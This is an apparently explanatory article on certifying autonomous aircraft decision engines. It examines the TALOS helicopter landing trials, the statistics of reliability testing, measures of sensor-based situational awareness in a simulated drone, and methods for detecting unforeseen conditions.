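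The paper concluded that AACUS was neither effective nor suitable for the mission, and that NAVAIR would not grant it a clearance. In the meantime, the U.S. Navy had announced that the American Helicopter Society had given the Office of Naval Research and Aurora its Howard Hughes Award for AACUS. The award and the paper's conclusion are compatible, because a system can be impressive engineering and still not be ready to replace a pilot.

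Another result in Costello's dissertation is harder to reconcile with the verdict. He showed a written procedure for landing a helicopter autonomously, based on the full set of SWEEP checks, to four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots. All four agreed that the checks would be enough to qualify a decision engine for the task if the assumptions behind them were valid.

The written procedure required a circle with no obstructions "that would hinder a safe landing". An experienced pilot can tell that a tumbleweed will blow away in the rotor wash and a rock won't. The commanders could agree to that wording without settling which bushes it ruled out, but TALOS needed a numerical limit. Its contract described an obstacle by the size of an 18-inch equipment case, and the software as programmed rejected anything 11 inches high.

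### Poor judgment or a poor requirement?

Many of the refusals in the desert came from the large safety margin. Costello's written procedure required a circle 75 feet (23 metres) across for the H-60, a bigger helicopter than the UH-1. TALOS required a circle 40 metres across, which has about three times the area. A human pilot ordered to keep that far from every 11-inch shrub would have refused some of the same sites, and nobody would have blamed the pilot's judgment.

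A smaller circle would have let TALOS land in more places but not helped with an obstacle inside the circle. If the programmers raised the height limit to ignore shrubs, TALOS would also ignore rocks of the same height. To treat them differently, it would have to recognise what an object is made of, or at least whether it will move. Costello and colleagues suggest better sensors and training images for this. That would probably add a learned component, and learned components are difficult to assure.

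The requirement did not cover the sandbags. Programmers could add a rule for them, but they would need another for each kind of marker that troops might use, and TALOS would have to distinguish a marker from a sandbag wall. The cost function is the obvious place to fix TALOS's tendency to take the first valid spot, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the score. On one flight at Quantico, the safety pilot took over to land closer to high-ranking officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. TALOS had no information about them, and a formula for scoring the ground would not have included them.

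So the requirements explain much of the poor performance. That is only partly reassuring to a certification official, because the requirements were the engineers' attempt to write down in advance what a pilot would decide on the spot. The engineers found another rule to add after each failure, but they could not tell from these flights how many more they would need.

It is also unclear whether poor performance in the field should prevent a safety-of-flight clearance. Costello and colleagues say that none of TALOS's decisions would have led to an unsafe condition, and under NAVAIR's manual, a clearance does not guarantee that an aircraft will perform its intended function. A helicopter that refuses half of its landing sites might therefore be safe enough to clear, even if it would be of little use to the Marines. In that case, they have shown that the Navy should not buy TALOS as it was, but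 not that it would be dangerous to fly.

This objection has some merit, but refusing a site is safe only if the helicopter has somewhere else to go. Searching uses fuel, and the delay may endanger Marines who are short of water. The spots near the road and the people on the ground are also worrying. Those landings might have ended without harm, but the safety pilot intervened before anyone could find out. Costello's dissertation also reports events near trees, outside the landing task, in which poor situational awareness could have caused an accident.

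### How much weight the study can bear

Aurora built TALOS as a technology demonstration and never intended it for service, and nobody designed the flights to support a certification. Costello and colleagues assigned the flights to the two kinds of test afterwards. They chose these 21 because later software changes did not affect how TALOS selected a landing site. This was a sensible use of expensive data, but NAVAIR never had to make a real decision, and the pass mark of 25 landings has no standing outside the study.

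The same test pilot was the safety pilot on every flight, and another pilot might have taken over from TALOS in different cases. A committee of flight-test experts with access to the data formed the conclusions, which reduces this problem, but the committee could not know what would have happened if the pilot had waited. One of the three authors worked for the company that made TALOS. That might have encouraged a favourable reading of the results, which is a concern for the favourable verdict on the developmental phase but makes the negative verdict on the operational phase somewhat more credible.

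Costello and colleagues also did not compare TALOS with human crews by sending other pilots to the same landing zones and recording how often they refused a site, picked a poor one or had to abort. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how far TALOS fell short. The officers judged it against their idea of a qualified pilot, which real pilots sometimes fail to meet too.

Still, the study gives good evidence that meeting a contract's requirements does not show that an engine can do a pilot's job. Moving from cleared ground to desert scrub was enough to expose the difference between the two on the first flight. TALOS would have treated tumbleweeds the same way with a different safety pilot or a stricter pass mark.

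### What 33 clean landings establish

The developmental phase's safety record seems stronger, with 33 landings and no failures. How strong it is depends on the failure rate the official needs to rule out.

The formula that gave three million landings for a failure rate of one in a million can also turn a number of landings without a dangerous failure into an upper bound on the failure rate. If the landings are independent and equally risky, an aircraft with a failure rate of about 8.7% per landing has a 5% chance of making 33 without a dangerous failure. The official can therefore have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 8.7%, or about one in 12. For larger numbers of landings, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of landings.

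| Landings without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 (the pass mark) | 11.3% |
| 33 (Quantico) | 8.7% |
| 79 (both phases, using the text's figure of 46) | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The landings can't rule out a failure rate as high as the bound, though TALOS may fail less often. Few officials would knowingly clear a helicopter that crashed on one landing in 50. Yet an engine that failed dangerously that often would have about an even chance of making 33 landings without a failure, and about a three-in-five chance of reaching the pass mark of 25.

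To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the program would need about 30,000 landings without a failure. TALOS averaged fewer than four landings per flight, so this would take about 8,000 flights. A single failure would raise the number of landings needed to about 47,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a Bayesian method, which starts with a belief about the system and revises it as evidence arrives. If an observer begins with no useful knowledge and sees the software run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). If we count landings instead of hours, 33 clean landings give TALOS an even chance of completing the next 33 safely and about a 9% chance of completing the next 330.

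An observer could be more optimistic only if they already had very good reason to trust the software. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. The observer would essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before the test began.

### The landings must resemble the mission

These calculations assume that the landings are alike and that their results are independent. Neither assumption is quite true of TALOS. If the same program receives almost the same input twice, the second landing adds little information. DEFTECH's *National Technology Day* (2018) says that the Office of Naval Research used one of Quantico's 71 landing zones for testing, a site with loose dirt and gravel made to resemble an urban area. The team moved obstacles between landings, but 33 landings on a small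 number of sites provide less evidence than 33 on different ones.

The landings also have to be a fair sample of those the helicopter will make in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software has no single reliability, because its failure rate depends on where people use it. They knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from results in another. For example, the team could not have learned how often TALOS would refuse a site in the desert from any number of landings on the cleared ground at Quantico.

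This conflicts with normal test practice. Developmental testers look for edge cases, such as the steepest permitted slope or an obstacle just large enough to matter, where they expect to find faults. Testing edge cases finds more faults per flight, but it does not show how often the faults will occur in service. To learn that, testers need to fly ordinary missions in their usual proportions, and most of those flights will be uneventful.

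The safety pilot's takeovers also make it harder to count failures. Each time the pilot took over, TALOS did not complete the landing it had chosen. Those approaches were the most likely to go wrong, so leaving them out makes the record look better. But counting every takeover as a dangerous failure would be too harsh, since some were for the convenience of people on the ground. A program that wanted to use these figures would have to decide before the flights which takeovers counted as failures.

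Every repair also weakens the record. Suppose Aurora added the cost function and a new rule for shrubs. The helicopter would then choose different sites, and the 33 landings would be evidence about a program it no longer ran. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software. To be confident in a repair from testing alone, the team has to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

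### Why testing can't reach the highest targets

Civil aviation uses much stricter targets than one in 10,000. The best-known is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

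Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to find and remove bugs, then use the rate of improvement to predict how reliable the software has become. In data from one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% after the programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

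The second approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, two are very unlikely to be wrong together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having people write 27 versions of one program and running them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so three landing programs might all fail on the same half-hidden wire.

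Testing is still useful, and the reliability of software can sometimes be measured. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in all. Twenty years after their first article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other writers had wrongly credited them with setting fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability a team can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the team can do.

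A military service may also have reason to accept a lower safety target. In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because a simple and cautious design may leave the crew exposed to the enemy. They add that where people already fail often, a moderately dependable machine could still reduce the risk. If crewed resupply flights are dangerous enough, one dangerous failure in 10,000 landings might be an improvement. Testing for that rate would take 30,000 landings, which is a lot but much closer to practical than a million years of flying.

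### What simulation can add

Simulation is the obvious way to get more landings. The Navy's process uses it before flight test to reduce risk and help testers find edge cases, but it could also produce landings in large numbers. If a computer takes one minute to simulate a landing, ten computers can simulate 30,000 in 50 hours.

Choosing a landing site suits this approach better than many other tasks in an aircraft, because a helicopter chooses only a few sites per flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program receiving ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet their target. A program receiving one input a day would need about 16 months, if each test still took a tenth of a second. But TALOS kept reassessing the ground all the way down, so a realistic test has to include the whole landing approach. Butler and Finelli also warn that slower systems usually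 take longer to process each input, and that testers need time to check whether each answer was right.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very large numbers of tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment rather than the number of tests. That equipment includes a harness, which feeds the software its inputs, and an oracle, the means of deciding whether each result was correct. Here the harness would have to imitate the ground, plants, dust, wind, lidar and helicopter.

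The flights at Quantico show how a test harness could mislead. TALOS had an inaccurate model of the helicopter, so in one flight it planned an escape route that the helicopter could not follow exactly. If the simulator had used the same model, the simulated helicopter would have followed the route perfectly every time, and no number of runs would have revealed the error.

The oracle can easily check whether TALOS kept 20 metres from every object over 11 inches high. But TALOS also met its written requirements when it chose a site too close to people. To catch that mistake, the oracle would need a complete description of the sites a good pilot would reject, and if engineers could write one, they could put it in TALOS. Experts could judge a sample of the simulated sites instead, but testing would lose much of its speed.

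Officials can gain confidence in a simulator by comparing its predictions with flights that its builders did not use to tune it. For TALOS, the builders could have modelled the landing zones at Twentynine Palms beforehand and predicted which ones TALOS would refuse. If the simulator had predicted the two refusals on the first desert flight, an official would have had some reason to believe its results for similar ground, whereas if it had found valid spots in all four zones, the official would have learned not to rely on it there. Flights used this way can add a few landings to the total and also check predictions that each support many simulated landings.

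Simulations can't fully replace flights. Suppose that 1% of real landings involve something missing from the simulator, such as loose netting or an unfamiliar kind of marker, and that the engine fails dangerously in one in ten of those. These cases alone would produce one dangerous failure in 1,000 landings, which is ten times the target of one in 10,000, and more simulations would not reveal the problem.

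A program could try to show that such surprises are rare. About 300 representative real landings without a surprise would give 95% confidence that they occur in less than 1% of landings. But if the official makes the worst-case assumption that the engine fails at every surprise, surprises must occur in fewer than one landing in 10,000, and showing that again takes about 30,000 real landings. To accept fewer landings, the official needs either some reason to believe that the engine will usually behave safely in new conditions or a way to keep it out of them.

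## Can an aircraft's awareness of its situation be measured?

An aircraft can avoid conditions it can't handle only if its software detects them in time. To do this, the software needs what pilots call situational awareness. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, published the most widely used definition in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

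Naval flight schools teach much the same idea. According to Costello and Xu in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, student aviators learn to diagnose what is happening around them and predict what will happen in the immediate future. The definition can apply to a machine without implying that the machine is conscious, because each level corresponds to something the software stores and computes.

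| Level | A helicopter choosing a landing site | A drone watching for enemy aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The height map has every bush, rock and person in the right place | The track matches the other aircraft's true position |
| Comprehension | The software distinguishes a tumbleweed from a rock | The software identifies the other aircraft as a threat |
| Projection | The software predicts that a moving vehicle will enter the landing zone | The software predicts when the threat will come within range |

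An aircraft can succeed at one level of awareness and fail at the next. In the desert, TALOS detected the Marines' sandbags correctly but had no way to interpret them as a landing marker, so a better lidar would not have helped.

### Why a correct rule is not enough

Suppose a helicopter's software must never land it within 10 metres of a person, and the code follows this rule perfectly. If the sensors misjudge someone's position by 15 metres, the helicopter could land on that person even though the code applied the rule correctly to the data it had. An engineer who checked only the rule and the code would find nothing wrong. In a University of Maryland news story, Costello says that the data reaching an autonomous system in real flights will probably be imperfect, and that its decisions may be unsound as a result.

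Pilots also act on a mistaken understanding of their situation, but training teaches them to question what they perceive and check it against other instruments, radio calls and the view outside. In a crewed aircraft, a system that detects other traffic usually advises the pilot, who can disregard a warning that makes no sense. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Technologies that separate crewed and uncrewed aircraft* points out that the same system in an uncrewed aircraft has to take control itself. A detection error then leads directly to a manoeuvre.

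Researchers commonly measure a pilot's awareness by freezing a simulation and asking the pilot what is happening, or by asking after the mission. Neither method lets pilots rate their own awareness during the flight, and Costello and Xu remark that pilots know their exact level of awareness only when they realise they have none.

Perception is easier to measure in a machine than in a pilot. A test team can record the aircraft's internal map throughout a flight, without interrupting the flight, and compare it with a survey of the ground. Comprehension is harder to measure this way, because a survey doesn't show whether a bush matters.

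### Turning a test pilot's opinion into a number

Aircraft designers faced a similar problem with handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly an aircraft. In the 1920s and 1930s, many thought that no objective standard could guarantee good handling because it depended so much on a pilot's opinion. By the 1940s, engineers had written the first specifications, which included a limit on how steeply the force on the control stick could change.

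Test pilots now rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published through NASA in 1969. The pilot answers a series of fairly clear questions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable and whether the workload is tolerable, and arrives at a rating from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 to 3 means the handling is satisfactory, 4 to 6 means it needs improvement, and 7 to 9 means the pilot has to work as hard as possible to get adequate performance. A rating of 10 means the aircraft is uncontrollable.

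Military specifications connect these ratings to quantities engineers can calculate before the first flight. One chart relates pilots' opinions to the aircraft's short-period motion, the quick pitching of the nose after a disturbance. A designer who keeps this motion within the chart's limits can expect pilots to approve of it.

The Navy adapted the scale for automatic carrier landings as the Pilot Quality Rating, which test pilots use to rate their confidence in the system. A ship's landing system needs a rating of 3 or better to be certified. The TALOS team later used the same scale for its helicopter.

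The scale gives engineers a target, but it measures a pilot's confidence in what the aircraft does, not the accuracy of the aircraft's picture of its surroundings. A helicopter may fly smoothly towards an obstacle missing from its map, and a pilot will rate it well until he or she sees the obstacle. The method therefore relies on the pilot having better awareness than the machine.

### Two takeovers near trees

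On 12 December 2017, the day before the final demonstration at Quantico, the UH-1 took off autonomously from a mock forward operating base and flew close to some trees. The safety pilot took over, flew past the trees and re-engaged the system. Costello reports a rating of 5 for this event. The next day, the helicopter climbed to a safe height at roughly the same place.

A worse case followed on 23 January 2018, when TALOS planned a route through some trees at takeoff. The safety pilot again took over, and this time the rating was 6. Costello writes that the helicopter would have had a mishap if the pilot had not intervened. Shortly afterwards, the helicopter flew autonomously for more than half an hour.

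The delay came from the software, not the lidar. The laser returns arrived quickly, but the software then took several seconds to add them to its height map and plan a route around the obstacle. The delay mattered most when the helicopter turned in the hover towards its departure heading, because the trees had been outside the lidar's field of view before the turn. At 20 knots, a helicopter covers about 30 metres in three seconds.

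The team added a pause before the helicopter started to move so that the software could finish its map. The problem did not appear again.

That is weaker evidence that the fix worked than it seems. If TALOS took off about as often as it landed, two of its roughly 33 departures at Quantico were dangerous, or 6%, and it later made about 46 departures in the desert without a recurrence. The calculation that gave 8.7% for 33 clean landings gives an upper bound of 6.3% on the rate of dangerous departures after 46 clean ones, so the desert flights can't rule out the rate before the fix. The desert plants were also much easier to clear on takeoff than trees.

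### Do the tree events contradict the landing study?

Both tree events happened during the six Quantico flights in which Costello and colleagues found no safety-of-flight issue with the landings. The two flights involved included 13 of the 33 landings, and the study's table marks both flights as passing every check the team made.

The dissertation's statement that none of the decisions would have led to an unsafe condition refers to the landing task in the later desert flights. Costello reports the tree events separately because they occurred on departure. The two accounts are consistent, but the landing results alone give too favourable a picture of the aircraft.

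A certification official can't fully separate landing from departure, because a helicopter that delivers supplies also has to leave. The official could still clear the landing function alone if a pilot flew the departures. For an aircraft with no pilot, the tree events belong in the safety record, and they are stronger evidence against clearing TALOS than the landing results are.

### A simulated drone with failing sensors

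Costello and Xu inferred from the tree events that an aircraft's awareness might depend on the quality of its sensor data in a way that engineers could measure. They had no suitable aircraft, so they built a test in AFSIM, a military simulation program that the Air Force Research Laboratory manages.

The imaginary aircraft is an unarmed surveillance drone that supports troops on the ground. If a threat comes within 20 nautical miles, the drone must withdraw, but it can continue part of its mission and return once the threat has gone. At 10 nautical miles, it must flee and may not come back. The drone could be lost if it leaves too late, and the troops could miss information they need if it leaves too early.

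The drone's radar and infrared sensor each measure the threat's azimuth (horizontal direction), elevation (vertical direction) and range. The software combines these measurements into one track, using the threat's speed and earlier detections to improve the estimate. Costello and Xu measured how far this track was from the threat's true position when the threat was 20 nautical miles away, and again at 10.

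To imitate degraded sensors, they added random errors to all six measurements. Each measurement's errors had a standard deviation, or typical size, of 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for the ranges. They ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations of these levels.

They then fitted a linear equation to the results at each distance:

Predicted track error = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *b*₆*X*₆

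Here, each *X* is the standard deviation of one sensor error, and each *b* is its weight in metres.

| Term | Weight at 20 nautical miles | Weight at 10 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −528.34 | −441.69 |
| Infrared azimuth, per degree | 57.43 | 49.67 |
| Infrared elevation, per degree | 54.11 | 46.85 |
| Infrared range, per nautical mile | 4.65 | −4.61 |
| Radar azimuth, per degree | 54.65 | 47.58 |
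| Radar elevation, per degree | 61.38 | 53.09 |
| Radar range, per nautical mile | −10.21 | −15.64 |

The six sensor errors account for about 82% of the variation in the track error (adjusted R-squared was 0.822 at 20 nautical miles and 0.818 at 10). All six had a statistically significant effect at both distances.

Four senior naval officers with experience of such withdrawals helped set the tolerances. They considered the drone's track good enough if it was less than 800 metres off at 20 nautical miles and less than 400 metres off at 10. Costello and Xu lowered these limits to 727 and 363 metres to allow for a 10% error in the equations. The drone's awareness is therefore sufficient for the decision to withdraw if the predicted error at 20 nautical miles is below 727 metres, and for the decision to flee if the predicted error at 10 nautical miles is below 363 metres.

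For example, suppose all six errors are 5. The weights at 20 nautical miles total 222.01, so the predicted track error is 5 × 222.01 − 528.34, or about 582 metres, which passes. The weights at 10 nautical miles total 176.94, which gives about 443 metres and fails. On this test, the drone could decide for itself when to withdraw but not when to flee.

In an earlier simulation of this combination, the track was 516 metres off at 20 nautical miles and 384 metres off at 10, both within the officers' tolerance. The inequality would therefore have rejected a drone whose awareness of its situation was good enough.

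### How reliable are the two inequalities?

Costello and Xu checked their equations on 25 new combinations, with each error chosen at random from the whole numbers between 3 and 7. On average, the predictions differed from the simulated track error by 6.2% at 20 nautical miles and 9.3% at 10. The largest differences were 20% and 30%, respectively.

Both of those misses overstated the track error. Costello argues that this is the safe direction to err, because the drone would leave early rather than late. He also attributes the very large misses to range errors above 5 nautical miles, which would be unlikely in a fielded aircraft. That explanation fits the 30% miss, but in the only other case above 20%, the range errors were just 3 and 4 nautical miles.

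An official cares most about whether the inequalities give the right verdict. At 20 nautical miles, they were right in all 25 check runs. At 10 nautical miles, they correctly passed eight runs and correctly failed ten. They wrongly failed the other seven, in which the track was within the officers' 400-metre limit, but they never passed a run that should have failed.

If the drone flees whenever its picture of the situation fails the test, a false alarm keeps the drone safe but deprives the troops of surveillance for the rest of the mission, even though the picture was good enough.

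Costello's dissertation lists all 729 runs, and the full set is less reassuring. In one run, the infrared sensor has small angular errors and a large range error, while the radar has the reverse. The equation predicts a track error of 620 metres at 20 nautical miles, which passes, but the simulated error was 968 metres. In another, the equation predicts 283 metres at 10 nautical miles, but the simulated error was 458 metres. A few entries look like recording mistakes, but the equation also underestimates the error in runs with settings similar to these two.

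So the equations can be wrong in the dangerous direction, even on the data Costello and Xu derived them from. The 10% allowance does not prevent this because it reflects the average miss in the check runs, although Costello and Xu describe it as covering the worst case.

### A worse radar that improves the score

The negative weight on radar range is the oddest part of the result. Taken literally, it means that making the radar's range measurements worse improves the drone's awareness. In the simulation itself, a worse radar can be enough for the drone to meet the officers' tolerance. With the other five errors at 5, the track at 10 nautical miles was 422 metres off when the radar's range error was 3, which missed the tolerance, and 348 metres off when the range error was 7, which met it.

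The effect depends on which sensor has the bigger angular errors. The simulated track errors at 20 nautical miles show this.

| Radar range error (nautical miles) | Radar angles poor (both 7°), all infrared errors 3 | Radar angles good (both 3°), infrared errors 5° azimuth, 7° elevation, 3 nautical miles range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 625 m | 475 m |
| 5 | 388 m | 601 m |
| 7 | 278 m | 659 m |

Fusion software commonly gives less weight to a sensor with larger errors, which would explain the pattern. A larger range error reduces the radar's influence on the track, which helps when the radar's angles are poor but does harm when they are better than the other sensor's. A linear equation has only one coefficient for radar range error, so it averages these opposite effects and represents neither correctly. Adding terms for combinations of errors would probably fix much of this.

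### One straight flight, repeated 729 times

In every run, the threat started 60 nautical miles away and flew straight at the drone at 300 knots, with both aircraft at 20,000 feet. Such a target is easy to track. A 5-degree error in direction at 20 nautical miles corresponds to more than 3 kilometres, but the fused track was only 516 metres off in the example with all errors at 5, because the software had refined its estimate over eight minutes of steady flight. If the threat turned or changed speed, the older detections would be misleading.

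Costello and Xu also reused the same random draws in every run. If the simulation produced an error of 0.73 standard deviations at a certain point in one run, it did so at that point in all the others. This makes the runs repeatable, but it also means that the errors in all 729 are scaled versions of one random sequence. The very small probabilities reported for the weights are therefore little evidence of how those weights would change with another sequence. Costello and Xu recommend repeating the experiment with many different draws. The University of Maryland's *Faculty Directory* lists a 2024 follow-up by them and a colleague, *Using Sensor Errors to Define Autonomous System Situational Awareness*.

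The tolerances also depend on the scenario. At 300 knots, the threat covers 800 metres in about five seconds and 400 metres in less than three. At 600 knots, it would cover the same distances in half the time, and the officers might have chosen tighter limits. Only four officers set the limits, so it's hard to know how much another group's would have differed.

The tolerances are more cautious than they look. The drone's decision depends on the threat's range, but Costello and Xu measured the track error in all directions. An 800-metre error to the side changes the apparent range at 20 nautical miles by only about 9 metres. The error in range can never exceed the total track error, so a drone that meets the tolerance estimates range at least that accurately.

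A more serious limit is that the simulated sensors could see in every direction and never lost track of the threat. The tree events at Quantico came from obstacles that had been out of view and from slow processing, and the simulation includes neither. The simulation tests how accurately a drone locates something it has already found. It also tests only perception, because the only other aircraft is always a threat and always flies straight in.

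### How an official could use the method

These faults concern the equations more than the method behind them. Costello and Xu began with a specific decision, asked people who make that decision how much error they could tolerate, and related that error to something engineers can measure. An official could ask for the same work on a real aircraft. For a landing helicopter, the test team could survey a site, fly over it and measure how far each object on the helicopter's map is from its true position. The team should also record what fraction of the objects never appear on the map, and how many seconds the helicopter takes to change its planned route after an object comes into view. A limit on that delay would have exposed the problem with the trees.

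*Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such tests have to cover. It describes a terrain model for small drones that combines government maps with satellite images. The satellite images show where the woods are, but the model takes its heights from elevation data that covers only bare ground, without trees or buildings. Where that data is coarse, the model can also miss a narrow ridge.

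The drone's own errors add to those of the map. Satellite positioning can be off by 1 to 3 metres, and the camera's mount may report the wrong angle. If a drone 100 metres above flat ground points its camera 20 degrees below the horizon, a 2-degree error in that angle moves an object's apparent position by about 33 metres. An official with separate evidence that the map, the positioning and the camera are each acceptable could still be wrong to conclude that the whole system is acceptable.

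Russell Bernal and colleagues test in stages, from single pieces of software to complete missions, from simulation to real flights, and from simple conditions to hard ones. They warn that processing delays make failures difficult to diagnose, because a slow computer can produce the same behaviour as a bad map. TALOS had this problem in December 2017, when it appeared to have misjudged the height of the trees.

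### Can the aircraft tell when its sensors are failing?

Costello and Xu knew the size of the six sensor errors because they set them in the simulation. A drone in flight would have to estimate its own errors before it could use the inequalities. Costello and Xu expect officials to hesitate over any aircraft that acts on its sensors alone unless its designers have programmed it to respond when the sensors degrade.

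Comparing the sensors with each other is the obvious check, but it can show only that something is wrong, not which sensor is more accurate. If the infrared sensor and the radar make independent errors in azimuth with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The readings would typically differ by about 7.1 degrees if both sensors had errors of 5 degrees, but also if one had an error of 3 degrees and the other 6.4.

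A third independent sensor solves this problem. If *D*₁₂ is the standard deviation of the difference between sensors 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs, then

σ₁² = (*D*₁₂² + *D*₁₃² − *D*₂₃²) / 2

and similar formulas give the other two. This works only if the errors really are independent. If all three sensors take their heading from the same faulty compass, their readings will agree and all be wrong.

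The estimates also need to be accurate. If the true errors are all 5 and the drone underestimates each by 10%, its predicted track error at 20 nautical miles is 111 metres too low, but the inequality allows only 73. At 10 nautical miles the prediction is 88 metres too low and the allowance is 37. Estimating one standard deviation to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 independent comparisons. The drone would have time to make these if a sensor degraded slowly over an hour, but not if it failed suddenly as a threat approached.

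Alternatively, the aircraft can estimate its chance of completing the mission rather than the error in each sensor. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) tested such a method, which they call competency self-assessment, on an uncrewed aircraft. They report that it captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve mission-critical outcomes. They intend it mainly to help human partners decide how much to rely on the aircraft. Without a human partner, the assessment itself would have to trigger a safe response, which requires a separate monitor.

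An official can test such self-assessments by comparing them with results. Among landings that the aircraft rated as 90% likely to succeed, about 90% should succeed. A few hundred landings could reveal a large mismatch at that level. Checking a claim of 99.99% would take far more landings, for the same reason that 33 clean landings are weak evidence about rare failures.

An aircraft's estimates of its chance of success can also be accurate on average but wrong in the cases that matter most. An aircraft that calculates this chance from an incomplete map will be overconfident wherever the map has left something out. On 23 January 2018, a self-assessment based on TALOS's own height map would probably have rated the route through the trees as safe, because the trees were not yet on the map. To catch that error, the self-assessment would need a record of which parts of the map the lidar had not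 yet scanned, or data from a sensor that did not depend on the map. It would also have to detect inputs unlike any the designers used to build it.

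## How can a decision engine be trusted in conditions nobody foresaw?

Conventional fault-handling software responds only to failures that engineers predicted, but an aircraft that flies without human help must reach an acceptable outcome after unforeseen failures too. A task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics calls this a significant gap in the development of autonomous systems (AIAA, *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities*, 2025).

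Nobody can list the unforeseen conditions beforehand, but an official can ask what kinds of surprise each safeguard would catch.

### Four kinds of surprise

Familiar things can become dangerous in a new combination. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a building site. A person or a ladder nearby is no cause for alarm, but a person on a ladder could be injured if the robot comes too close. Similarly, an aircraft may be able to handle either of two faults alone but not both at once. Testers can't try every combination, because even 20 separate conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

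Some objects and events don't fit any of the program's categories. TALOS had no category for a landing marker, so it treated the Marines' sandbags as obstacles.

A learned component can also fail when the data reaching it changes, even if every object in view is familiar. In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) expect landing-site detectors trained on labelled examples to work best in places like those in the examples. Snow, low sun or a replacement camera could change the images enough to cause errors. The component would still produce an answer, so an observer might not notice that anything was wrong.

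Finally, an enemy may create the unforeseen conditions. Jamming drowns out a signal, spoofing replaces it with a false one, and decoys or camouflage deceive the sensors without interfering with any signal.

### Why an enemy undermines the test record

Test landings can support an estimate of the failure rate only if they resemble the landings the aircraft will make in service. Suppose an engine misreads one pattern of camouflage netting, which turns up at one landing site in 10,000. In ordinary use, this fault causes at most one bad landing in 10,000. But an enemy who discovers it can lay the netting at every site the aircraft is likely to use. The failure rate then depends on what the enemy knows and how much netting they have, so it can't be predicted from earlier landings, however many there were.

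The enemy can also change tactics after testing ends. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops, concludes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes assumptions about possible threats. A clearance for use in war should therefore state what the officials assumed an enemy could do. If a new jammer appears, the officials need to review the clearance even if nobody has changed the aircraft.

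### Setting limits that the aircraft can check

The simplest response is to define the conditions in which the engine may act and have the aircraft detect when it is leaving them. The FAA advises designers to start from specific tasks, because a term as broad as "autonomous aircraft" does not help them define suitable requirements. For a task such as landing on unprepared ground, engineers can set limits on slope, wind and clear space. Costello and colleagues propose using the SWEEP checks as such limits and having the aircraft revert to known behaviour when it reaches one.

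Each limit needs a sensor that can detect a breach in time. TALOS stopped updating its wind estimate at 50 feet, so it could not have detected the wind rising above a limit after that. The aircraft must also act before it reaches the limit, because it needs time to move away.

This approach works for conditions that someone has thought to measure. Engineers can write "wind below 20 knots" as a limit, but "no unfamiliar markers on the ground" would require the aircraft to detect markers it cannot identify.

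### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many learned components give a confidence score with each answer. The score can be high for an object unlike anything in the training data, because the component compares only the categories it knows. A separate check can measure how similar a new scene is to scenes that people have judged safe.

Ganai and colleagues built such a check into FORTRESS, their system for robots and drones in unfamiliar surroundings. Before or during normal operation, a language model lists general kinds of failure, such as "Worker Injury" or "High Temperature". An embedding model then turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings are close together. It does the same with a description of the objects that the robot's cameras detect. The distance between the scene's vector **s** and the failure's vector **f** is

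*d* = 1 − (**s** · **f**) / (‖**s**‖ ‖**f**‖)

A small distance means the scene is close in meaning to that failure. Ganai and colleagues decide how small is too small using conformal prediction, which sets thresholds by ranking known cases. They take *N* descriptions of safe scenes and choose α, the fraction of safe scenes they will tolerate flagging by mistake. The threshold Δ is the largest distance for which at least (1 − α)*N* of the safe scenes are that far from the failure or farther. The robot treats a new scene as unsafe if its distance *d* is less than Δ.

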